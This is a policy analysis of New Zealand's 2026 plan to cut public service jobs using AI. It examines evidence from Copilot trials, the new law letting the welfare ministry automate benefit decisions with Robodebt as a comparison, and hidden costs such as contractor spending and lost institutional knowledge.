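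The government might not need new money for all of this. Kāinga Ora, the state housing agency, paid for a technology upgrade of about $170 million by first making simpler savings and changing how it worked. Littlewood and colleagues want other agencies to do the same. But under the sinking lid, a department would have to save enough to meet its budget cut before it could put further savings towards technology. If ministers fund the business cases in Budget 2027, the money will arrive at about the same time as the first 5% cut, leaving two years to buy the systems, make them work and remove the jobs.

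## Whether AI can save enough staff time

Even if the new systems arrive on time, they will have to save enough work for a smaller staff to manage the rest. The day after she announced the cuts, Willis called AI "incredible" at reducing the time that mundane tasks take, according to Newstalk ZB's *Let's get out of the 80s* (2026). But interest.co.nz wrote that it was unclear how much money faster use of AI would save.

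### An hour out of every working day

Cutting 8,700 of about 63,700 posts removes 13.7% of staff time. If the amount of work stays the same, the 55,000 people who remain would each have to do 15.8% more, so work that now fills a 7.5-hour day would have to take about an hour less.

Mergers and ended programmes would save some of the hour, so AI does not have to save all of it. The remainder depends on how much time those changes save and on which staff lose their posts.

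| Situation | Posts to cover | Time to save per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cut, spread across all staff | 8,700 | 61 minutes |
| Mergers remove 1,900 posts first | 6,800 | 48 minutes |
| Departments must also offset 2,400 new posts | 11,100 | 76 minutes |
| The whole cut falls on the 39,000 staff outside front-line roles | 8,700 | 100 minutes |

The second row shows the requirement if mergers remove one in ten jobs at the 32 smaller agencies. Each programme that ministers end would lower it further. If ministers keep their promise to protect the front line and find no other savings, office staff would have to do their present work in a little over three-quarters of the time (last row).

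### What the government trials measured

The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest published trial. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, 20,000 officials at 12 organisations had licences for Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that New Zealand's business ministry later tried for ministers' letters. In a survey near the end, 7,115 users chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour a day, while 17% noticed no clear saving.

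These figures are people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without the software. Only 36% of licence holders answered the survey, and those who liked Copilot may have been more willing to reply. But the average may also be too low, because some people got their licences a month late, Christmas interrupted the last weeks, and many users were still learning. Although 82% did not want to go back to working without the tool, the Government Digital Service could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

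One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at individual tasks. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week, licence holders kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot, recording how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About a third returned their diaries, which described about 1,400 tasks in total.

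The analysts then made two corrections that the larger trial had not. They counted time spent on a task as a loss if the person threw away what Copilot produced or did the task only because Copilot was available.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
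| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The last two rows are based on only 22 and 14 cases. In the other rows, drafting keeps nearly all of its saving, while data analysis and editing lose most of theirs. The correction for new tasks is right for estimating how many staff a department needs. An adviser who uses Copilot to summarise research that would otherwise have gone unread may well give better advice, but the summary adds to the day's work.

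The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better. They analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less well, although the diaries had recorded a time saving for data analysis. The test was too small to settle the matter, but the contradiction is a reason to be careful with time savings that users estimate themselves.

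The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the output of those who had it. But the department interviewed only six of these colleagues and did not measure output directly, so productivity may still have risen.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published the most recent of these evaluations in January 2026. It gave Copilot to 3,549 central office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Its evaluators surveyed 1,716 users and, unlike those in the other two trials, a large group of non-users (2,535). They used regression to compare users with non-users who had similar jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. DWP (2026) estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

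This is a better design, but licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured how fast they worked beforehand. Keen users may already have been faster. The 19-minute figure also looks like an average of the eight tasks rather than their sum, because DWP gives larger savings for two of them, 26 minutes for finding information and 25 for writing emails. If so, someone who does several of the tasks in a day could save more than 19 minutes.

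Australia tested the same software before Britain did. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* came out in October 2024, when the British trials were just starting. New Zealand's seven-person trial at the business ministry was too small to support an estimate for the whole public service.

### Turning minutes into posts

Twenty-six minutes is 5.8% of a 7.5-hour day. If all 63,700 staff saved that much time, the total would equal the work hours of 3,700 people, or 42% of the planned cut. Using the British benefits department's lower figure, it would equal the hours of 2,700 people. Both estimates assume that prison officers and social workers save as much time as office staff, which the trials give little reason to believe.

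| Daily saving | Equivalent posts if all 63,700 staff save it | Equivalent posts if only the 39,000 outside the front line do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 3,700 | 2,250 |
| 19 minutes | 2,700 | 1,650 |

Departments would remove that many posts only if every minute saved went towards abolishing a job. In practice, the savings are spread across many staff. About 17 people would each have to save 26 minutes a day to free the equivalent of one full-time job. A team of six would free about a third of a job, so its manager cannot remove anyone without leaving work undone.

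Large teams doing similar work can more easily pool the time they save. At the current turnover rate, a team of 17 processing applications loses nearly two people a year, and its manager could leave one of those posts empty. This is probably the most realistic way for an AI assistant to reduce staff numbers without redundancies. It suits a processing centre better than a prison wing, where an officer must be present for the whole shift however quickly the paperwork gets done.

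AI's usefulness varies among office jobs too. Participants in the British trials found Copilot useful for administrative work and for handling large numbers of documents. Policy staff said it struggled with nuance and conflicting views, and staff who worked with legal text said every word had to be right. Use was also uneven. About 80% of licence holders in the 20,000-person trial were active users, but at most 23% used Copilot in Excel in any month.

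Someone also has to check what the software writes, and the Government Digital Service concluded that its use required human oversight at all times. Users who estimate the time saved on a first draft may count their own checking but leave out the extra time a manager spends correcting it. If staff check less, the saving looks larger but more mistakes get through.

Users at the British benefits department said they spent the time they saved on work they considered more valuable, such as planning, running projects and supporting senior leaders. That may be good for the public, but it leaves the number of staff unchanged. Allen and colleagues make a similar point, citing Ed Humpherson, the head of Britain's statistics regulator, who argues that efficiency can mean more output for the same cost. A New Zealand department that has to lose a seventh of its staff would need the saved time to cover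 for the people who left, so it could not also count on better planning or faster projects.

Demand may grow as well. New Zealand's benefits ministry will have more pensions to process, and AI could create work for officials. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), a report on a Dutch plan to cut the civil service, raised the possibility of floods of complaints. Someone who would once have given up on a complicated appeal can now have AI write it in a few minutes, and an official still has to deal with it. If AI made New Zealand's officials 10% faster but the public sent in 10% more work, almost the whole saving would disappear.

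### What newer AI could change

All these trials tested software from 2024 or early 2025. The Government Digital Service left Copilot's agents out of its research because Microsoft introduced them partway through the trial. Participants who experimented with them found that they struggled to identify which documents an answer came from. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and can carry out long tasks as agents.

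An assistant shortens a task that a person still does, whereas an agent can do the whole task and leave a person to check the result. If software halves the time a task takes, an official must have about two hours of such work a day to save the required hour. If an agent cuts the time by 90%, 68 minutes is enough.

Agents could also concentrate the savings in particular tasks instead of scattering them across the day. Suppose a team of ten spends a third of its time sorting letters and drafting replies. If agents take over 90% of that work, the manager can plan for a team of seven. So 26 minutes a day is a poor forecast of what office staff could save by 2029, and it is probably too low for departments that get agents working well.

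A department that uses agents has to give them access to its records and permission to act on them, but many New Zealand agencies still keep their data in separate systems. Staff would also have to check longer pieces of work. A wrong sentence in a letter is fairly easy to spot, but an agent that misreads a rule early on may produce a complete and convincing file based on the mistake.

Some of the best evidence on how more capable AI affects output comes from programming, where researchers can count both the work people do and the products they release. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. People still have to agree on what to build, test the software and fix what goes wrong, so faster coding can leave more work waiting at the next stage.

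Government work has similar queues. AI may let an adviser draft three briefings in the time one used to take, but the minister has no more time to read them. A department that counted drafts or meeting summaries would therefore overestimate how many staff it could do without.

The same study also gives the government some support. A 30% rise in output is nearly twice the 15.8% that the plan requires of each remaining public servant, and would let a department do its present work with 23% fewer people. Programmers may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can test much of what they write, and a team can release software more often without making it more useful. The study still suggests that gains of the size the government needs are possible in some kinds of work, but it does not show that a whole public service can achieve them in three years.

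### What officials told ministers to expect

Cabinet papers warned ministers that efficiency gains from AI and digital technology could be slow to arrive, Tilo reported, citing The Post newspaper. The papers added that a tight cap might lead agencies to bring in more contractors and consultants. A department could then reach its staff target without AI having saved any work.

Officials had some figures for staff savings, but these came from the model of shared computer systems, not from trials of AI. According to the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* (2026), the modellers assumed the same percentage saving for back-office processing and front-office support, and a higher one for the technology staff most directly affected. They based both percentages mainly on officials' judgement.

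The modellers said the staff savings would remain estimates until someone had designed a workforce to run the new systems. They acknowledged that their savings assumptions "may seem aggressive", but argued that New Zealand's government has more duplication to remove than other governments that have done the same. That is a reasonable argument for closing duplicate payroll systems, but it offers little evidence of how quickly AI could help a social worker or a fisheries inspector. The modellers also applied the largest percentage saving to technology staff, whom departments will need to introduce AI at all.

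Allen and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that AI has done well in some narrow trials, but question whether it can support job cuts, mergers and better services all at once. People who understand how government works would leave when agencies needed them to redesign it, and lower spending on consultants would make outside help harder to get. The proposed cuts at the GDDA are an early example of this risk.

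### Has any country done this before?

In the PSA's *Poll* (2026), a June statement that opened the union's election campaign, national secretary Duane Leo said there is no evidence of any country replacing public servants with AI "at the scale this Government is betting on". Three weeks earlier, in the PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026), fellow national secretary Fleur Fitzsimons had made the stronger claim that no country had evidence that AI *could* do this. Both welcomed AI as a way to make public servants more productive. The union has an obvious interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its claim can be checked against other countries' experience.

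The closest comparison is the Netherlands, where the government plans to cut 25,000 civil servants, about 15% of the total, in an AI-led efficiency drive. As in New Zealand, the police and armed forces are exempt. The Dutch government expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Experts told The Straits Times that public services lag behind private firms in using AI and that many tasks are still hard to automate. The Dutch plan has not yet produced a result that could prove the union wrong.

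The United States has made large cuts by different means. It reduced its federal workforce by nearly 10% by November 2025, according to CBPP's *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. That is more than 200,000 people, over three times New Zealand's core public service. One method was to offer employees months of full pay if they agreed to resign.

Canada plans to cut 16,000 full-time equivalent staff by 2028–29, just under 5% of the total, leaving about 330,000. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) proposes to do this through attrition and voluntary departures as far as possible.

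Britain's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, has made a cut almost as deep as the one New Zealand plans. *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (Markson, 2026) reports that the department went from 6,190 to 5,390 full-time equivalent staff between September and December 2025, after offering people money to leave. The British civil service as a whole kept growing.

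Australia has taken the opposite position on jobs. The Department of Finance's briefing *AI in Government* (March 2026) states that the government "has no intention of using AI to remove jobs" and wants AI to improve the quality of the public service.

None of these cases contradicts Leo. The American and British cuts show that a government can quickly shrink an organisation's staff by a tenth or more without waiting for AI, but they do not show that software took over the work. New Zealand's Inland Revenue is a better precedent for replacing labour with technology, but it relied mostly on conventional software and lost about a seventh as many staff as the government now plans to cut.

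Fitzsimons's stronger claim was also reasonable when she made it, because the published government trials had measured minutes saved but had not tested whether a department could run with fewer people. But the lack of precedent is only weak evidence that the plan will fail, because capable AI agents are so new that no government has had time to reorganise a whole public service around them. Still, New Zealand has no proven method to copy, and the Dutch, who are attempting a cut of similar depth, do not expect their full savings until six years after New Zealand's deadline.

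## Letting computers make welfare decisions

Automating a decision removes the official from the case, which can save far more staff time than an AI assistant can. But a mistake can reach the public before anyone in government has seen it. The Ministry of Social Development gained a broad power to automate decisions about benefits and pensions shortly after Willis announced the job cuts.

Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026, the day after the Budget, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the government used urgency, a procedure that let it skip the select committee stage, when the public can comment on a bill. Most of the law took effect on 1 July.

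### What a computer may decide

From July 2023 the ministry had clear legal authority to automate only some decisions about child support payments. The government later extended that authority to a few other processes, such as reapplications for Jobseeker Support, the unemployment benefit. The government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removed those limits. The ministry can now approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under any legislation it administers, and under welfare programmes outside legislation.

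Louise Upston, the social development minister, said the ministry would automate decisions that are "straightforward and do not require discretion". Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* that it will not use generative AI for these decisions. The clause that grants the power contains neither limit. The ministry's standard for automation covers machine learning, in which software derives patterns from data. It also covers decisions that call for judgement, provided a manager has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risk. A future chief executive could therefore automate much harder decisions without going back to Parliament.

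The uses announced so far are simple. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement for MPs, describes three uses.

| Process | Computer keeps paying | Computer cuts or stops payment | Official decides | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of a benefit | Client confirms that nothing has changed | Client misses the deadline | Client reports a change | 1 July 2026, in stages |
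| Medical certificate for a health-related benefit | New certificate shows no change | Client misses the deadline | Client's eligibility is in question | 30 November 2026 |
| Dependent child turns 18 | – | Caregiver does not confirm that the child is dependent and studying | Caregiver replies | 4 September 2026 |

The ministry began on 1 July with the orphan's benefit and the unsupported child's benefit, which go to people raising children whose parents cannot, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026).

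People who miss a deadline can lose their payments. The ministry must normally give 20 working days' notice of a review. If the client does not reply, the ministry suspends the benefit, and for many benefits it must also suspend most of the client's other payments. After eight weeks it cancels them, and the client has to apply again, though some pensioners have two years before this happens. Clients with a good reason can ask for more time, but if they need it to provide a medical certificate, they generally have to ask before the deadline.

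The bill also gave existing practice a firmer legal basis. The ministry was already automating 33 processes, according to advice it released (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). In reply to an information request, it acknowledged that its website listed only two in October 2025 (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). In the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), officials said that continuing without a law change was not viable. They withheld the legal advice behind that view, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry's lawyers thought any of the 33 processes were unlawful.

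### What the government expects to save

Upston said automation would give case managers more time to help people find work. The Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reported that officials defended automation as a "no-brainer".

The ministry's best evidence is the Winter Energy Payment, which it grants automatically to more than 900,000 people to help with heating bills. Officials estimated that doing this by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. That is about 12 minutes for each payment, or the equivalent of 92 full-time jobs over a year. They also estimated that automating the child support decisions had saved the ministry from hiring about 150 people.

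The ministry has already made these large savings, so it cannot count them again towards the 1,300 or so posts it would lose in a 14% cut. Officials thought the new process for children turning 18 might even be less efficient, because staff would have to decide how long each child should stay on a caregiver's benefit. The ministry will also still need its case managers if they spend the time they save on conversations about work, as Upston intends.

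The forecast savings come from paying out less in benefits. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) expected its Budget 2025 automation package to save $158 million by mid-2029, with the yearly saving reaching $84 million. Most of that came from an earlier law on yearly reviews. In the 2026 law, only the change for children turning 18 saves money, about $20.5 million over five years.

Upston said the law did not change who was eligible. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) counters that the government cannot design a system to pay out less and then promise that it will not affect who gets paid. Both can be right about the rules they describe. People who have become ineligible and do not reply will stop receiving money they should not get, but people who are still eligible and miss the letter will lose money they should get. The disclosure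 statement gives only a combined total for the two groups.

### Helping, recommending and deciding

The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, defines automated decision-making broadly, to include software that sorts or scores cases for an official, recommends an outcome, or makes the final decision. The same mistake is easier to catch under some of these arrangements than others.

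Suppose a mother's son turns 18 in October while he is still at school. He depends on her, so she should be paid for him until the end of the year. She posts the ministry's form back on time, but nobody records it.

If the software only helps, it gives an official a list of children about to turn 18. The official opens the mother's file, sees that the son was at school in June and rings her. She explains that she sent the form, and her payment does not change.

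If the software recommends a decision, the official sees a message that the caregiver has not replied and a suggestion to remove the son from her benefit. The official can still ring her. But an official with 200 such cases to clear may approve them all with little checking, much as most reviewers at the business ministry accepted Copilot's first drafts with few changes or none.

If the decision is automated, the software removes the son on his birthday and the payment falls. The mother is then the first person who can spot the error, and she has to contact the ministry to get it fixed.

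| Arrangement | Who can catch the error before the payment falls | Who can catch it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software helps | The official, as part of the job | The mother, then a reviewer |
| Software recommends | The official, if there is time to look beyond the recommendation | The mother, then a reviewer |
| Software decides | The mother, if she checks that her form arrived | The mother, then a reviewer; staff who monitor the system |

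The ministry had automated this process before the new law. When a caregiver did not reply, the computer kept the child on the benefit until 31 December, which sometimes meant paying for a young person who had left school. Under the new law, the computer takes the child off the benefit if the caregiver does not reply, so the mother in the example loses money because the rule changed as well as because a computer applies it. A different rule could keep most of the efficiency by letting software continue payments by itself but refer every proposed cut to an official, although the ministry would need staff for those cases.

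### How Robodebt worked

Critics of the law most often cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover benefit overpayments. GISWatch's *Social (in)security and social (in)justice* describes it as an automated programme to save money by finding discrepancies in the income people reported. The Australian government tested it in 2015 and expanded it in 2016.

People on Australian benefits report their income every two weeks, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme compared these reports with the tax office's yearly income figures. When the two did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If the person did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

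Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job and spends the second half on a benefit, correctly reporting no income.

| | Real income per fortnight | Income assumed by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on a benefit, no work | A$0 | A$1,000 |

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, even though the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs, or work for only part of the year.

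The scheme was unlawful because the legislation based payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. The government had to establish that a debt existed before it could demand the money, but the scheme left people to prove that they owed nothing. From 2017, tribunal members rejected averaged debts in individual cases. The department did not appeal, and kept using the method for other people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way was invalid.

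The government had by then claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2020 it also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Alexandra Sinclair (2026), in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*, compares a projected saving of A$1.7 billion with a cost of A$2.4 billion so far. Sinclair calls the whole cost compensation, but about three-quarters of it appears to be refunds and cancelled debts.

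A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention the problem. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". Morrison rejected the finding.

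*Automated Decision-Making in Government*, an Australian MP's policy paper, describes financial hardship, mental distress and, in some cases, links to self-harm and suicide. It also lists the commission's main proposals for automated decisions: a specific legal framework, more transparency and independent oversight.

### How far the comparison holds

Robodebt applied one piece of arithmetic to hundreds of thousands of people, without using AI in the modern sense. The New Zealand ministry has given an assurance that its system follows fixed rules and is not like ChatGPT, but fixed rules offer little protection against a similar failure. A simple rule can still be wrong for everyone it affects, although it is easier to inspect and test than a language model.

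Both systems also count a lack of response against people. Robodebt inferred a debt when people did not supply evidence, and New Zealand's system stops a benefit when they do not reply. People who are ill, have moved house or struggle with official letters are the most likely to miss a deadline, and many of them need the money most. Officials acknowledged that some disabled people may find it hard to respond in time.

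New Zealand's automated welfare decisions also differ substantially from Robodebt. Parliament has authorised them, whereas Robodebt had no lawful basis. The announced uses do not involve estimating anyone's past income or creating debts from an average. The ministry can check whether a reply has arrived, provided its records are right. A mistaken suspension can leave someone without rent money the same week, but a quick reviewer can reverse it before it becomes a debt the person owes for years.

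Clear legal authority can also make harsh decisions harder to challenge. Australians could defeat Robodebt in court because its method broke the law, but a New Zealander who loses a benefit after missing a letter may find that the ministry applied a harsh rule correctly.

Keeping officials in charge does not prevent every error. The ministry wrongly suspended some benefits after staff processed an earlier law change, according to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). But a faulty rule in a computer affects every client it covers on the same day, while a case manager's mistakes affect only one caseload.

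### Arguments for slowing down

Sinclair wrote two days before the bill passed, so the criticism was of the wider plan to replace staff with AI. Sinclair argues that governments that automate to save money tend to rush, and that fixing the harm can cost more than they saved. People can't switch benefits ministries the way they can switch banks, so the state owes them openness and fairness as well as speed. Officials who leave judgements to software may also lose the ability to make them, and would then struggle to notice when the software goes wrong.

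Sinclair also warns that New Zealand is too small to negotiate with overseas AI companies and would find it expensive to leave them. That is a stronger argument against buying AI agents for the whole public service than against the ministry's reviews, which use fixed rules. Sinclair's point about lost skill applies to both. If officials stop handling routine reviews and the ministry then cuts their jobs, fewer people will know how to check the computer's work or take over if it fails.

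The Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, reached a similar position in *Algorithmic Government*, published on 4 June. The PSA quoted the paper's main recommendation, that AI should be "an augmentation to, rather than a replacement for, human judgement" where decisions affect people's rights. The institute supports using AI in government to raise productivity and speed up responses. It wants a planned programme with staff training, and fears that many small extensions of AI could leave officials supervising systems they no longer control.

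Applied strictly, the institute's principle would rule out the third arrangement, in which software decides, as well as some automation that helps people. Few people would want an official to spend 12 minutes approving each Winter Energy Payment. The principle is most convincing for decisions that take money away, and it works only if the official has the time and authority to disagree with the software. A department that loses a seventh of its staff will find it harder to give officials that time and authority.

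Officials have good arguments for automation. Automatic payments arrive sooner and spare people from asking face to face, which some young Māori mothers have described as stressful and stigmatising. Software also treats identical cases the same way, which two case managers may not do. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), an Australian guide for public agencies, accepts that well-designed systems can improve consistency, but only when agencies use them for suitable decisions.

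### Which safeguards are binding

The new law requires the ministry to have a standard for automated decisions and to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about it. The standard must cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) contains the current version, which the ministry made three weeks before the bill passed.

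Under the standard, the ministry must tell people the outcome of an automated decision, who is accountable for it and how to challenge it. A person must handle the challenge and be able to look beyond the narrow decision the computer made. Someone who still disagrees can go to a benefits review committee, then to an appeal authority and, in some cases, the courts.

CCS Disability Action objects that the ministry can rewrite the standard without Parliament. That is true of the details, although the ministry must now consult the two watchdogs and keep all seven topics. There are other weak points:

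- The chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard.
- A manager can accept any risk of bias that remains after the ministry has tried to reduce it.
- The ministry has to monitor each system regularly but needs to carry out a full compliance review only every three years, so the first system might not have one until mid-2029.
- The standard applies only where a decision has "no substantial human involvement", and it does not define "substantial". An official who approves every recommendation unread might be enough to take a system outside it.

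Other protections come from general law or voluntary promises.

| Rule | Binding? | What it does for someone with a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Act | Yes | Gives rights of review and appeal |
| Ministry's automation standard | Yes, but the ministry writes it and can make exceptions | Requires an explanation and a human reviewer |
| Privacy Act | Yes | Lets people see and correct their information |
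| Human Rights Act and Bill of Rights Act | Yes | Restrict discrimination |
| Official Information Act | Yes | Lets people ask for the reasons and the internal rules behind a decision |
| Algorithm Charter | No | Records agencies' promises on fairness and openness |
| Māori data sovereignty principles | No, unless a law or contract includes them | Guide how agencies should treat Māori data |

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) told MPs that the Privacy Act does not expressly deal with the risks of automated decisions. It wanted specific protections closer to those in Europe, where people can contest decisions that a computer makes alone. The office supported the stronger safeguards in the 2026 bill but remained concerned about giving the ministry such a broad power. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises on the quality of new laws, also warned of the risks.

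The courts may offer more help than they once did. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), a man challenged errors in a criminal record that Ministry of Justice software had produced. *Automation under review*, a note on the case by the law firm Simpson Grierson, reports that the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that judges could not review the errors because a computer had made them. The ministry had already corrected the record, so the court did not finally settle the point.

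The Ministry of Social Development has signed the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* compares the charter with Canada's directive on automated decisions, which the Canadian government has reviewed four times.

Protection is weakest for Māori, who are over-represented among people on benefits. None of the standard's seven topics covers the Treaty of Waitangi or Māori data. The ministry has a separate ethics framework with guidance on the Treaty, but it did not consult Māori specifically on the proposals. A critic told RNZ (2025) that the ministry's data could easily reflect bias against Māori, Pacific people and immigrants, and that the ministry should consult affected communities first.

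In their February 2025 advice, officials said they expected automation to be consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, but conceded that treating all clients the same might not satisfy the principles of equity and active protection. The disclosure statement that MPs received in May 2026 repeats most of that passage but omits the concession.

In April 2026 the government asked the Law Commission to review automated decisions across government. The Law Commission (2026) said New Zealand had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use such decisions lawfully and consistently. The commission will examine whether officials who rely on software recommendations need rules too, and whether Māori need specific protections. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028, around the time of the final 5% budget cut. The government of the day will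 decide whether to act on its advice. CCS Disability Action wants the ministry to keep automation out of decisions on disability payments until the review's safeguards are law.

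## Hidden costs and how to detect them

A department can cut its salary bill without saving the country anything. It may pay contractors to do the same work, lose the people who understood it or come to depend on a costly software supplier. It may make slower or worse decisions, or leave the public to do more for themselves. Critics of the plan have warned of all five, none of which would change the $2.4 billion in the Budget.

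### Contractors under the last staff cap

Under the staff cap that John Key's government set in 2009, spending on contractors and consultants rose from $278 million that year to $550 million in 2017, according to BusinessDesk's *Most govt depts spending more on consultants*. That is an average increase of almost 9% a year. Consumer prices rose by less than a fifth over the whole period.

The figures came from the office of Labour's Chris Hipkins, an opponent of the cap, and covered only 22 of the 29 departments. They also do not show how much of the money was spent on work that employees would otherwise have done, since departments hire contractors for short projects under any government. Still, the increase is large enough to make the officials' warning about caps credible.

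National tried to avoid a repeat when it returned to office. RNZ (2025) reported that the party had promised to cut operating spending on contractors by $400 million a year by June 2025, compared with 2022/23. Willis's *Brakes Put On Contractor And Consultant Spending* said that contractor and consultant spending across the public sector fell by $274 million, or 13%, in the year to June 2024. She later said that savings were on track to be more than double the target and that the "gravy train" was over, according to Inside Government's *Consultant ‘gravy train’ well and truly spent says Minister*.

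Official data support her on this point. Contractors and consultants accounted for 5.3% of the core public service's workforce spending in 2024/25, the lowest share since the Public Service Commission began collecting the figures in 2017/18. Departments had cut employees and contractors at the same time, so the first round of job cuts did not simply shift the work to contractors and consultants.

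The share rose to 6.3% in 2025/26, or about $444 million. *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service* (Poole, 2026), a post on the right-leaning Kiwiblog, puts the sum at $655 million, up 7.2% in a year. The difference is probably capital spending, which the Public Service Commission's percentage leaves out. Poole describes the whole sum as spending on consultants, but the Commission does not separate consultants from contractors. Staff numbers grew by 2% in the same year, so contractors were not filling in for a shrinking workforce.

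Capital spending will matter more as departments automate. RNZ reported that agencies across the wider public sector spent $1.22 billion on contractors and consultants in the nine months to March 2025, and that half of it was capital spending, often for computer upgrades. If a department replaced 50 clerks with a system that contractors build and maintain, it would report fewer staff, and its operating share might barely move. Readers would need the combined operating and capital figure to tell whether the change had saved money.

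### What the first round of job cuts achieved

The coalition's first cuts took the core public service from its peak of 65,699 full-time equivalent staff in December 2023 to 62,968 a year later, and departments made about 2,028 people redundant in that time, according to the Public Service Commission's *Public Service Workforce Data* (2025). By June 2026 the count had risen to 63,912, only 312 below its level in September 2023, shortly before the coalition took office.

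Departments paid about $117 million in redundancy to 2,130 people in the two years to June 2026, yet ended the period with 375 more staff than they started with, so those redundancies cannot be counted as a lasting reduction in the size of the public service. Some of the money did help to change the mix of jobs, as ministers wanted. The Department of Corrections, for example, forecast that it would add almost 1,100 people in 2024/25 alone.

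The Public Service Commission told Willis in *Outcome of the Fiscal Sustainability Programme* (2024) that it had cut its own workforce from 202 to 164 that year and expected to save about $3 million a year in staff costs. Payments to 17 departing employees came to $1.2 million, and legal fees, recruitment and other costs of the change added $113,000. On those figures, the savings would cover the costs in about five months.

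The Commission did not put a value on the work it stopped doing. The team that plans the public service workforce and measures its size shrank from 9.5 to 7 full-time equivalent staff, and the Commission saved $130,000 by dropping improvements to its data sets. Its staff count was back to 201 by December 2024, mainly because it had taken over the Crown Response Office and its 42 staff. Transfers like this can hide job cuts at the agency that gains staff and make it look as if the agency that loses them has cut jobs.

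### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

Experienced public servants know which rules have awkward exceptions, why a system behaves oddly and whom to call when it fails. Much of this is not in any manual, so their replacements have to learn it themselves, sometimes by making the same mistakes.

New Zealand's agencies reorganise so often that losing institutional memory is a constant risk. Allen and colleagues cite research by Annika Naschitzki, who counted 484 public sector restructurings between 2018 and 2021, more than two a week. They expect the new cuts to further weaken institutional memory, which has been eroding for three decades.

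Naschitzki's number is a count of reorganisations, however, and is weak evidence of how much knowledge was lost in each. Most of them took place while Labour was expanding the workforce, so governments that add jobs also restructure.

The Ministry of Education's staff numbers fell from 4,387 in June 2024 to about 3,840 a year later, then recovered to 4,185 in June 2026. Many of the new employees support pupils with learning needs, so the ministry may have gained useful skills in schools while losing knowledge at head office. Total staff numbers don't show these gains and losses separately.

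Willis responds to such worries by saying that the earlier growth had not given the public enough in return. In 2024 she said she was "really comfortable" asking agencies to provide the same service for less money, according to RNZ's *Geohazard monitoring staff consider voluntary redundancies under cost-cutting drive* (2025). The nearest published measure of lost knowledge is unplanned turnover, which was 10.8% in 2026, but it counts a recruit who leaves after six months the same as a specialist who leaves after 20 years. Years of experience lost in each occupation would be a better measure.

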